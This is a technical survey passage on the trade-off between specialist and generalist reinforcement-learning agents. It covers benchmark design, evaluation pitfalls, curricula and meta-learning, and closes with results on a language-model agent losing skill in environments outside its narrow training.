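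*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives MiniGrid's reward for reaching the goal as

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}.$$

A failed episode earns 0. With a maximum of 100 steps, an agent that solves every episode in 55 steps averages about 0.5. If the shortest route takes 10 steps, an agent that follows it in 55% of episodes and fails in the rest also averages about 0.5. The average reward alone doesn't show whether an agent is slow or unreliable, so the share of episodes solved should be reported with it.

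Random generation makes it easy to produce new levels but harder to find out why an agent fails in them. The random seed, the number from which the generator builds a level, determines the walls, the goal and the starting position together. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend combining random generation with features that the researcher can set directly.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out in *XLand-MiniGrid* that some MiniGrid tasks vary the goal but none vary the rules by which objects behave. In their environment, rules, goals and objects can all change from task to task, and the researcher chooses the layout of the rooms separately. For example, a rule might turn a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when the agent puts them next to each other, and the goal might be to place the red circle next to a green one. The agent sees neither the rules nor the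 goal, so it has to discover them over repeated trials.

The suite comes with ready-made sets of up to three million combinations of rules, goals and objects. Nikulin and colleagues trained a memory-based agent with all the rules but without some types of goal, then tested it on 4,096 tasks with the missing goal types. It scored far lower on these than in training, even in the simplest set of tasks, where the agent does not have to trigger any rules first.

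Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide distributional shifts into five kinds: changes in where episodes start, what the agent observes, how its policy turns into actions, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. They changed these components in a gridworld and compared DQN, A2C and PPO. The methods' ranking depended on which component changed, so a claim that one method is more robust than another needs to specify the change.

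The agents in that experiment kept learning after each change. Wibowo and colleagues reported the immediate effect separately from a recovery score, because an agent's performance can drop sharply and then recover quickly. Only the immediate effect measures zero-shot generalisation.

### Changing one visual feature at a time

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to images. It is a video game in which the agent runs and jumps to the right, not a gridworld. It has 34 pairs of training and test settings. The two settings in a pair differ in one visual parameter, such as the background colour, but have identical physics and rewards.

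They also prove that changing only the picture is equivalent to changing the policy. Let O_ξ(o|s) be the probability that the game shows picture o in situation s under visual setting ξ. An agent that chooses actions from the current picture then behaves in situation s according to

$$\pi_{\xi}(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\,O_{\xi}(o \mid s).$$

The agent's return in the altered game equals the return that π_ξ would earn in a version of the game where the agent sees the situation directly. The alteration doesn't make the game harder, so any loss of return must come from how the agent responds to the new picture.

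Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents ten times on each pair. An episode counts as a success if the agent covers nearly the whole course before time runs out.

| What changes | Pairs | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Loss of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
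| Colour of the level | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |

With an image filter, the agents still covered 88% of their usual distance but rarely finished. Measuring only distance would have missed most of the damage. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, to include both mild and severe cases, so the averages do not show how common such failures are in general.

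The success rates should also be compared with those of a blind policy, which ignores the screen and always runs right and jumps. This policy succeeds in 59% of episodes, and in five of the six groups the trained agents did worse than that in the test setting. On a scale where the blind policy scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the background result falls from 0.76 to −0.41. However, the blind policy earns a much lower return than the trained agents. The game penalises every jump, and the policy's average return is about −5,000, whereas the trained agents averaged better than −1,000 in every group, even in the test settings.

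Some techniques meant to make agents robust, such as randomly cropping and resizing the training images, prevented them from learning the game at all. Cherepanov and colleagues think the cropping and resizing disturbed the positions the agent needs to time its jumps. Randomly changing colours and covering patches of the image avoided this problem and improved test results in seven of the eight hardest pairs, although large gaps remained.

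### Filling the cross-evaluation matrix

Testing one agent in two gridworld settings shows how far its score falls after a single change. To measure a trade-off, researchers also need to train agents in the other settings and compare their scores.

The researcher first chooses which features will vary, such as the room that contains the goal, and fixes everything else. The researcher then divides the contexts into training, tuning and test sets. If wall layouts also vary, every test should use new layouts, including the test of a specialist in its home setting. Otherwise the specialist may score higher there because it has memorised the walls. The test set can contain values between those in training, such as a medium-sized room after training on small and large ones, or values beyond them. Results for the two kinds of value should be reported separately, since an agent may handle one and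 not the other.

The researcher then trains one specialist for each kind of context and one generalist on all of them, giving every agent the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort. With three kinds of context, the generalist gets a third as much experience of each as the matching specialist. Training a second generalist for three times as many steps shows whether this difference in experience affects the results. Each kind of agent needs several training runs because results vary from run to run.

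Every agent then plays every kind of test context without further learning. The scores form a cross-evaluation matrix, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set. To make the columns comparable, the researcher rescales the score S_ij of agent i in context j:

$$N_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij} - S_j^{\text{random}}}{S_j^{\text{best}} - S_j^{\text{random}}}.$$

Normalisation sets random play to 0 and optimal play to 1. If random play earns 0.05 in a MiniGrid task and optimal play earns 0.91, an agent that earns 0.48 has a normalised score of 0.5.

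The following scores are invented for illustration. The goal is in room A, B or C, and the agent can see the whole grid.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| A, B and C | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Each column shows how much lower the generalist scores than the specialist in one room. The difference is 0.05 in rooms A and B, and 0.08 in room C. Each row shows how well one kind of training carries over to other rooms.

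The agent can see which room contains the goal, so it could follow the matching specialist's policy in each room and beat the generalist in every column. These performance gaps therefore don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

### When the specialist is the better choice

Whatever the cause of the difference, a user still has to choose between the trained agents. If the user's goals are mostly in room A, the choice is between a specialist that scores 0.98 there and averages 0.40 elsewhere, and a generalist that scores 0.93 there and averages 0.90 elsewhere. Choosing the generalist therefore lowers the score in room A by 0.05 and raises the average elsewhere by 0.50.

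If a fraction q of episodes comes from elsewhere, the specialist averages 0.98 − 0.58q and the generalist 0.93 − 0.03q. The two are equal when

$$q = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{cost} + \text{gain}} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.50} \approx 9\%.$$

The specialist is the better choice only if fewer than about 9% of episodes come from elsewhere. At 5%, the specialist averages 0.95 and the generalist 0.93. At 20%, the specialist averages 0.86 and the generalist 0.92.

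The break-even point depends on which rooms the other goals are in. If they are all in room B, the generalist gains 0.36 and the break-even point rises to 12%. If they are all in room C, it gains 0.64 and the break-even point falls to 7%.

Normalised scores can also distort the choice, because they give equal weight to the range from random to optimal play in every room. If that range, measured in actual reward, is half as large elsewhere as at home, the gain of 0.50 is worth only 0.25 on the home scale, and the break-even point rises to 17%. Normalised scores suit comparisons of how well agents play, but a user who cares about total reward should calculate the break-even point from the original returns.

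### A zero-shot test on a 3×4 grid

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a textbook grid of three rows and four columns. One cell is blocked. Two cells on the right end the episode, the upper one with a reward of 1 and the one below it with a reward of −1. Each step has a small penalty. The agent moves in the direction it chooses with probability p, and otherwise slips to one side or the other. An agent moving up past the −1 cell has a 2.5% chance of slipping into that cell when p is 0.95, and a 17.5% chance when p is 0.65. When slips are common, a longer route away from that cell can be better.

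The successor features in an earlier section predicted which abstract states an agent would pass through. Nikulski and colleagues extend the idea so that one learned table of predictions, τ, serves environments with different rewards and different chances of slipping:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbf{p}^{\top}\,\tau(s,a)\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The vector **w** describes the rewards, and **p** describes how the environment responds to actions. The agent can evaluate its actions in a new environment by inserting new values of **p** and **w**, without relearning τ.

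The researchers trained this agent in four settings, combining two values of p (0.65 and 0.95) with two step penalties (0.02 and 0.2). They compared it with an earlier method that represents rewards but not slipping, and with two narrower versions of their agent. They then tested all four methods on a grid of 620 settings, with p from 0.65 to 0.95 and penalties from 0.01 to 0.20, and computed the optimal policy for each setting.

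| Agent | Training settings | Average error in Q-values | States with the optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | Two values of p, two penalties | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Earlier method | The same four settings | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Only the penalty varies | p fixed at 0.8, two penalties | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Only p varies | Two values of p, penalty fixed at 0.1 | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The earlier method's value estimates were most accurate slightly below p = 0.8, close to the average of the two values of p used in training. The method could not represent the difference between these two settings, so it apparently learned a compromise, as it did when it merged the values of states A and B.

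The agent trained with a fixed penalty ranked last on the accuracy of its Q-values but second on the quality of its actions. This can happen because an error that shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount doesn't change which action has the highest value.

This zero-shot test is lenient because Nikulski and colleagues gave the agents the correct description of every test setting, so the agents did not have to notice that anything had changed. All but 31 of the 620 settings also lie within the range that the main agent trained on. In a separate experiment, the agents had to estimate the rewards and the chance of slipping during their first 50 steps. The main agent adapted quickly in all the new environments, while the alternatives adapted in only some.

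The percentage of optimal actions across the nine cells where the agent has to choose does not measure lost reward, because a mistake beside the −1 cell can lose far more reward than a slightly longer route elsewhere. The study also reports averages over all the settings, without comparing the agents to a specialist for each one, so it measures how well they generalise but not how much worse they do in a setting than an agent trained only on it.

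### MiniGrid tasks after 20 practice episodes

Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, let agents practise before scoring them. The method, ULEE, trains an agent in four-room grids without rewards for the tasks it will face later. A second agent looks for difficult goals, and ULEE selects those that the first agent is likely to reach sometimes but not always. It judges difficulty by the first agent's success after several attempts at a goal, rather than on its first attempt.

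The trained agent then faced MiniGrid tasks with different layouts. It had 20 episodes to practise each task before scoring began. Its network did not change during practice, but the agent could remember its observations, actions and rewards from previous episodes, which a zero-shot test does not allow.

Pappalardo tried two ways of defining goals during training. In one, the agent had to reach a particular count of each type of object in the grid. In the other, it had to reach a particular arrangement of the whole grid, including its own position. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over four training runs for six of the 14 tasks.

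| Task | Random play | Object-count goals | Arrangement goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.16 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| UnlockPickUp | 0.00 | 0.68 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.35 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| DoorKey, 16×16 | 0.00 | 0.11 ± 0.12 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| FourRooms | 0.02 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |
| Empty room, 16×16 | 0.05 | 0.23 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.36 |

The agents trained on object counts did far better at unlocking doors, and the differences in Unlock and UnlockPickUp are much too large to be due to chance. The agents trained on arrangements seem to have done better in the large empty room, where the task is only to reach a place, but that difference is 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.2, so it could be due to chance. The results therefore suggest but don't establish that there are two kinds of specialist, each better at what it practised.

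In a separate test on unseen tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, ULEE's average return rose to as much as three times its first-episode level over 30 episodes of practice. Scores after practice are therefore not directly comparable with zero-shot scores. The MiniGrid results also don't include agents trained directly on each task, so they don't show how much a specialist would have gained.

### How measurements mislead

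If test grids are harder or easier than training grids, the difference distorts the generalisation gap, as it did when the goal moved closer in the five-by-five grid. Normalising against optimal play corrects for this. If researchers can't calculate optimal play, they can make the test easier instead, as HackAtari did with most of its modified games.

Some randomly generated grids have no solution, for example because a wall encloses the goal. If a tenth of the test grids are unsolvable, even a perfect agent solves only 90% of them. A search program can find these grids before the test. In XLand-MiniGrid, agents can also make a task unsolvable by triggering a rule that uses up the only copy of an object they need. Those should count as the agent's failures, because a better agent would have avoided them.

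Choosing an agent by its test score makes it look better than it is. Suppose a researcher saves 20 versions of an agent during training, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 128 episodes. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to succeed about 58% of the time by luck. In KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the highest score each run reached, separately for the training and test settings, to see whether an agent could overcome a visual change at any stage of training. The test scores are therefore upper estimates of what a user would get, since the user would have to pick a version without seeing the test results. Choosing the version on a separate tuning set avoids this problem.

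Too few training runs can make a break-even point meaningless. Suppose that scores in the example with rooms A, B and C vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. With five runs of each agent, the 0.05 loss in score has a margin of error of about 0.06. The true loss could be anywhere from zero to 0.11, which puts the break-even point between 0 and 18%. Twenty runs of each agent would narrow that range to roughly 4% to 14%. Leaving out bad runs also makes results look more consistent than they are. Leike and colleagues removed the worst quarter of their runs because A2C was unstable, but a user who trains one A2C agent may get a bad run.

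An average score can hide complete failures. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses five-by-five grids in which the goal earns 1, lava earns −1 and running out of time earns 0. An agent that reaches the goal in 80% of grids and the lava in 20% averages 0.6, the same as an agent that reaches the goal in 60% and runs out of time in the rest. The study therefore reports the share of grids solved and the share that end in lava separately.

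Nikulin and colleagues found that easy tasks dominate the average in XLand-MiniGrid, and recommend the 20th percentile, the score that an agent exceeds in about 80% of tasks. In two of Pappalardo's three sets of XLand-MiniGrid tasks, however, ULEE earned nothing in 60% of the tasks even after practice, so its 20th percentile was zero, the same as that of an agent that failed every task. Reporting several percentiles along with the average avoids both problems.

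A small gap may also mean only that the agent never learned its training task, as with the policy that always pushed left. Cherepanov and colleagues found small differences in return in some pairs where the agents failed in both settings. This is one reason they also report distance and success.

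## Does training on more varied environments remove the trade-off?

An agent trained on several kinds of environment can match or nearly match specialists in their own environments if it gets enough training and can tell which environment it is in. When a generalist falls short of a specialist, better training often closes part of the gap. The rest of the gap can occur because the generalist lacks information.

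### More levels of the same game

Early experiments measured variety by the number of training levels. Cobbe and colleagues compared two networks in CoinRun. Training on more levels greatly improved the deeper network's success on new levels and lowered its success on training levels by only about one percentage point.

In a harder version, CoinRun-Platforms, the agent has to collect several coins while avoiding monsters, and it sometimes has to backtrack. Agents trained on it for 2 billion steps.

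| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The training score fell at first, as the levels became too numerous to memorise, and then rose again. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored higher on levels they had never seen than agents trained on 100 levels scored on those same 100. Variety therefore improved both scores, with no trade-off. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training score to an implicit curriculum, because a large random set includes easy levels where an agent can learn skills it needs in harder ones. Even the best agents in the table had not finished learning. With unlimited levels, the score stopped rising at about 20, after roughly 6 billion steps.

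The pattern was similar in RandomMazes, a gridworld in which the agent sees only the cells around it. When the number of training mazes increased from 1,000 to an unlimited supply, the score rose from 92 to 99 in training and from 68 to 99 on new mazes.

In the later Procgen experiments, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent reached the next level only by completing the current one. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

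Training longer on the same levels may not improve performance on new ones. In the Procgen game Heist, Keshari increased training on 200 levels from 8 million to 25 million steps. The agents then averaged 6.94 on the training levels, about twice the score of random play, but 3.00 on new levels, still no better than random play. The longer runs also used larger batches and fewer updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training time.

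### One policy for four kinds of map

The level-count experiments vary only the number of levels, so they do not compare a generalist with specialists.

In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal using a laser scanner. Their program generated four kinds of map: sparse maps with scattered obstacles, mazes, networks of passages that meet at odd angles, and maps built from tiles that mix open areas with corridors. Every policy trained for 100 million steps, so the policy trained on all four kinds had about a quarter as much practice on each kind as the specialist trained only on that kind. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on 1,000 new maps of each kind, averaged over three training runs.

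| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Passages | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The combined policy scored within half a point of the specialist on three kinds of map and 1.6 points ahead on mazes. Each policy's average over the four kinds varied by one to four points from run to run, so these results are effectively ties.

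The specialists failed in different ways. The sparse-map specialist drove straight at the goal and hit something in 96.7% of the mazes. The maze specialist coped better with sparse maps, but without walls nearby it sometimes overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

Both the maze specialist and the combined policy failed in about a quarter of the mazes, mostly by running out of time. Specialising did not prevent these failures, but giving the policy better information prevented most of them. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues rewarded all the policies for progress along a planned route. A policy without memory solved 70.3% of the mazes, and one with memory solved 81.0%. A policy that also received the directions of the next stretches of the route solved 98.8%.

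### The cost in speed

Speed is the main measure in drone racing, but success rates do not show a loss of speed. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared specialists trained on one track each with a generalist that had never flown those tracks.

| Track | Specialist's lap (seconds) | Generalist's lap (seconds) | Extra time |
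|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 10% |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 37% |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | 9% |

The generalist flew 14.5% slower on average, which makes its laps about 18% longer. On a wider set of 40 unseen tracks, it succeeded in 69.8% of attempts and the specialists in none. The specialists had each effectively memorised one flight path. When the researchers added a gate on a specialist's usual path, the specialist crashed soon after passing through it, even though the gate required no change of route.

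An earlier generalist succeeded in only 2.4% of attempts on the unseen tracks and was also slower. On the three tracks in the table that the earlier generalist could complete, the new generalist's lap times were 38% shorter on average. Better training improved both generality and speed, so much of the earlier generalist's slowness came from weaker training rather than a trade-off between the two.

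Green and colleagues then trained the new generalist further on single tracks. It matched or beat the specialists' lap times, and on average needed 23% as many training iterations as a specialist starting from scratch. This recovers the speed on one track, but the resulting policy may no longer be general. When the researchers trained an agent on the four tracks one after another, its success on each earlier track fell to zero once training on the next one began.

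The generalist's remaining loss of speed may come partly from observing only the next two gates, whereas a specialist can learn the whole track and position itself for a later turn. A generalist with memory could in principle learn the track during its first lap, but Green and colleagues' version with memory flew no faster. Either the later gates matter little or the agent did not learn to remember them.

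### One controller for two drones

Training can also vary the drone. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to race a 3-inch and a 5-inch drone without telling it which one it was flying. The larger drone has about twice the thrust for its weight. In simulation, the generalist earned 18% less reward than the best specialist on the smaller drone and 23% less on the larger one. The specialists crashed in nearly every flight with the other drone.

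Some specialists had trained with random variation of up to 30% in their drone's physical characteristics. They also crashed on the other drone, because the ranges of characteristics for the two drones did not overlap. But the variation did affect how well they flew their own drone. The table gives average rewards for the 3-inch drone.

| Variation in training | In simulation | On the real drone |
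|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 8.1 |
| Up to 10% | 77.6 | 59.7 |
| Up to 20% | 69.0 | 55.6 |
| Up to 30% | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| Wide enough for both drones | 64.7 | 49.3 |

The agent trained with the least variety performed best in simulation but by far the worst on the real drone, because no simulator matches a real drone exactly. Adding a little variety to the training was enough to compensate for the mismatch, and adding more lowered the reward.

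Ferede and colleagues gave the generalist the drone's characteristics, and also recent actions and states, but found no clear improvement. Knowing the characteristics should have helped if the generalist lost reward because it did not know which drone it was flying. However, they suggest that the extra inputs may need longer training or different settings, so the cause of the loss is still unclear.

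Experiments with a simulated humanoid robot provide clearer evidence that missing information can cause the trade-off. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to copy recorded human movements, either in normal conditions (the specialist) or with varying wind and gravity (the generalist). In the in-distribution test, the average joint position error was 117.2 for the specialist and 132.7 for the generalist. Adding a module that inferred the current conditions from recent movements reduced the generalist's error to 121.5, closing about 70% of the gap. In conditions outside the training range, the specialist's error rose to 194.7, compared with 145.9 for the generalist with the module.

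### Training time and conflicting updates

Green and colleagues trained their drone generalist for 500 million steps, while each specialist stopped improving after about 25 million. In the same number of steps, a racing team could train specialists for about 20 tracks, so a generalist saves training only if the team expects to fly more tracks than that or cannot know the tracks in advance.

General training can also be more efficient when tasks share skills. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares one training run on 16 robot tasks with 16 separate runs. The combined run achieved a similar improvement with 2.9 times fewer network updates, although the specialist policies remained slightly better on average.

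Learning several tasks at once can be slow because an update that helps one task may harm another. Suppose a network has two adjustable numbers. Task 1 would improve fastest if they changed by (3, 1), and task 2 if they changed by (−1, 1). Adding the two gives an update of (2, 2). To a first approximation, the effect on a task is the dot product of the update with the direction that task prefers:

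$$(3,1)\cdot(2,2) = 8, \qquad (-1,1)\cdot(2,2) = 0.$$

Task 1 improves and task 2 makes no progress because task 1's update is larger. Larger rewards alone can cause this. If both updates are first scaled to length 1, both tasks improve by the same amount.

In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found both problems when they trained one agent on many robot-control tasks. With a standard algorithm, training on many tasks instead of one lowered the average score, but the loss was due to how the agent was trained. They rescaled the rewards, changed how the critic learns values, gave the agent a learned description of each task and used a much larger critic. The larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement, and updates for different tasks conflicted less often as it grew. On a set of 20 difficult humanoid tasks, the agent needed half as much experience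 and one-fortieth as many updates as the best single-task methods.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to train specialists first and then teach a single policy to copy them. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) describes a robot hand that handles ten objects. Specialists trained for 1,000 updates per object succeeded in 94.3% of trials on average. A single policy trained on all ten objects together by reinforcement learning, with the same inputs and 10,000 updates, reached only 56.0% by the end of training.

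A generalist that learned from the specialists' successful runs reached 68.3% using only the sensors available on a real robot. The specialists also had exact information from the simulator and recorded human movements to follow. The 26-point gap between them and the generalist therefore reflects both the effect of generality and the effect of having less information.

### Choosing levels to practise

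A varied set of levels includes some that the agent has mastered and some that it cannot solve. If every attempt at a level ends the same way and rewards depend only on success, the agent cannot learn which of its actions were better. *No Regrets* (2024) therefore selects levels by their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which concerns language models, instead estimates regret as zero for problems the model never solves and as the share of failed attempts for all others.

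| Attempts solved | Estimated regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated regret favours levels the agent has only just begun to solve, while learnability favours those it solves half the time. Neither rule prioritises a level the agent has never solved, even though it may be solvable. The agent has to work up to such levels through easier ones. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an agent trained only on the hardest environment never solved it. Agents that first trained on easier versions all reached 100% success, except one whose training included only the two hardest.

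Liu and Chen's PATH method (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, makes this progression explicit. In a 15-by-15 gridworld, each training path starts with an empty room and adds up to five blocks at a time until the room has 60. The agent moves to the next level once its average reward passes a threshold, and abandons the path if it stays stuck for too long. After enough paths have ended, a second phase concentrates on levels with high estimated regret, where returns have recently exceeded the critic's predictions.

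Liu and Chen tested PATH on 1,000 randomly generated grids and ten difficult hand-designed mazes. They compared it with random sampling and two regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL, of which only ACCEL edits its levels. All the agents had the same number of updates.

| Method | Random grids solved | Hand-made mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 95.0% | – |
| PLR | 97.7% | about 80% |
| ACCEL | 97.6% | about 80% |
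| PATH | 99.4% | 98% |

PATH was still in its first phase when training in this gridworld ended, so its advantage came from the order of the levels, not from estimating regret. In BipedalWalker, where it reached the second phase, it solved 11% of 1,000 random terrains, compared with 4% for ACCEL and 1% for random sampling.

The study included no specialists, but its results imply that training a separate one for each random grid could raise the success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points over PATH. The specialists might still find shorter routes.

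The quality of the levels matters as well as their order. Green and colleagues generated drone tracks by placing gates along smooth curves. When they placed the gates at random instead, the generalist's combined score for success and speed fell by half. Compared with keeping the same tracks, replacing a track once the agent's reward on it stopped changing raised the score by 10%, while replacing tracks at random lowered it by 3%.

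An agent can also get more variety out of the levels it already has. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) used a cross-shaped gridworld with the goal in the centre. In each of four training tasks, the agent started at the end of a different arm, against a different background colour. On the best routes, the colour was enough to determine which way to move, so an agent could rely on it alone. An ordinary PPO agent failed when the background had a new colour.

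Explore-Go begins each episode with a random number of exploratory moves and then trains the agent from wherever it ends up. The agent therefore sees every colour in every arm, and it succeeded with new colours. Practice away from the best route is wasted if the agent will only face the original four tasks, but it need not worsen the agent's final policy for them.

### Agents that adapt to each environment

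A policy that cannot identify its environment has to compromise between the environments it might be in, but an agent that learns from its first attempts can stop compromising once it knows enough about its environment. Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents across many environments to do this. Some of these agents learn in context, meaning that their network's weights stay fixed and only the record of experience given to the network changes.

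Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, trained such a network entirely on randomly generated environments with two to a few dozen states. Its input is a table with one row for each pair of state and action, containing the number of times the agent has tried that action there, the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state. A five-by-five grid with four actions gives 100 rows of 27 numbers, however many episodes the agent has played. During training, a program calculated the best actions in each environment exactly, and the network learned to predict them from incomplete tables.

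The researchers then tested it on two ordinary grids and on FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes. They compared it with Q-learning and with UCB-VI, which learns a model of the environment and favours actions it has tried less often. The table shows the median number of episodes before each method converged.

| Environment | In-context network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grid | 6 | 16 | 469 |
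| 5×5 grid | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

These counts leave out the network's earlier training, while the other two methods had no prior training. The input table also grows with the square of the number of states, and the method assumes the agent can see the full state.

An agent like this earns less than a specialist mainly while it is adapting. Suppose it earns nothing in its first six episodes in an environment and plays perfectly afterwards. It loses 60% of the possible reward if it stays there for ten episodes, but only 0.6% if it stays for 1,000. A specialist trained in that environment would not lose this reward.

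Agents adapt only to the kinds of change that training covers. Grigsby and colleagues tested this in ColorGrid, where the agent has to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. They could rearrange the 81 cells in any order and give each cell a new reward. Agents had six episodes to adapt to each task. Training on either more layouts or more sets of rewards improved performance on new tasks, but agents needed a varied mixture of both to close the gap between training and test performance.

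Agents trained on 10,000 simulated walkers with different bodies, but rewarded only for walking forward, had a similar limit. They adapted to new bodies but did not learn to crouch or walk backward when the reward changed. Grigsby and colleagues' own method, MetaBFM, trains one network that can either follow what it learned from the training rewards or infer a new reward from experience. In the second mode, the network learned the new behaviours over repeated episodes but was noticeably worse at walking forward. A user can choose the mode, so the network can do the familiar task well and still adapt to unfamiliar ones.

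### Lasting costs and training costs

The part of the trade-off that more varied training cannot remove comes from missing information. For example, an agent cannot detect before its first move whether a motor's commands are reversed. Memory can limit the performance loss to the time the agent needs to identify its environment, but it cannot undo a crash on the first attempt. Extra variety can even increase the loss by adding environments that the agent has to tell apart.

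Long training, conflicting updates and practice on unsuitable levels make the agent harder to produce. They need not lower its final performance, though they will if training stops too early or the network is too small. The navigation policy shows that a generalist can match its specialists even with much less practice on each kind of map. It is less clear how much of the drone generalist's loss of speed is permanent. To find out, researchers could show it the whole track and keep training it on many tracks at once. If it regained some speed, that part of the loss came from its inputs or its training, not from having to fly many tracks with one policy.

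## Do language-model agents trained in a few environments lose ability elsewhere?

A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text and can often make some progress in an environment it has never trained in. Narrow training can therefore erase ability as well as fail to add it, whereas an agent trained from scratch has no earlier skills to lose. In the main experiment on this question, reinforcement learning in one environment usually lowered a small language model's scores in others, but the size of the loss varied greatly.

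To measure how much ability an agent loses in other environments, a researcher has to test the same model there before and after training. The generalisation gap does not measure this loss, because it compares scores in different environments after training. If an agent scores 73% in its training environment and 15% in another, the gap is 58 points. But if it scored 34% in the other environment before training, it lost only 19 points there, and most of the rest of the gap comes from what it gained in its training environment.

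Language-model agents can lose ability elsewhere because an update that helps on one task may harm another. This can also happen when an agent learns several tasks at once, but in narrow training the agent gets no experience of the other tasks that would correct the harm. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In an extreme case, the drone agent that trained on four tracks in turn could no longer fly each earlier track after moving on.

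### One model in four text environments

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, trained a language model in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, and four environments that communicate through text:

- ALFWorld sets household tasks, such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer.
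- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that matches a description.
- Sokoban is a grid puzzle where the agent pushes a box onto a target without getting it stuck.
- SciWorld is a simulated laboratory with tasks such as finding out whether a substance conducts electricity.

The training method, GRPO, has no critic. The agent attempts the same task eight times, and each attempt with total reward R gets the advantage

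$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the eight attempts. Success earns 10 and failure 0. If two attempts succeed, every action in those two gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every action in the other six gets about −0.58. The method also penalises the agent for drifting away from the model it started as, but it computes this penalty only on tasks from the training environment. Nothing directly protects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

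The original Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had little ability to lose there. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained it in WebShop for 20 steps, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. They then trained separate copies of the resulting model in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban for 150 steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the last four saved versions of each agent and three training runs.

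| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 |

Training in ALFWorld raised the score there by 47 points and cut the WebShop score by more than half. Training in WebShop had a similar effect on the ALFWorld score. The Sokoban score hardly changed after training in either environment, though it was low to begin with.

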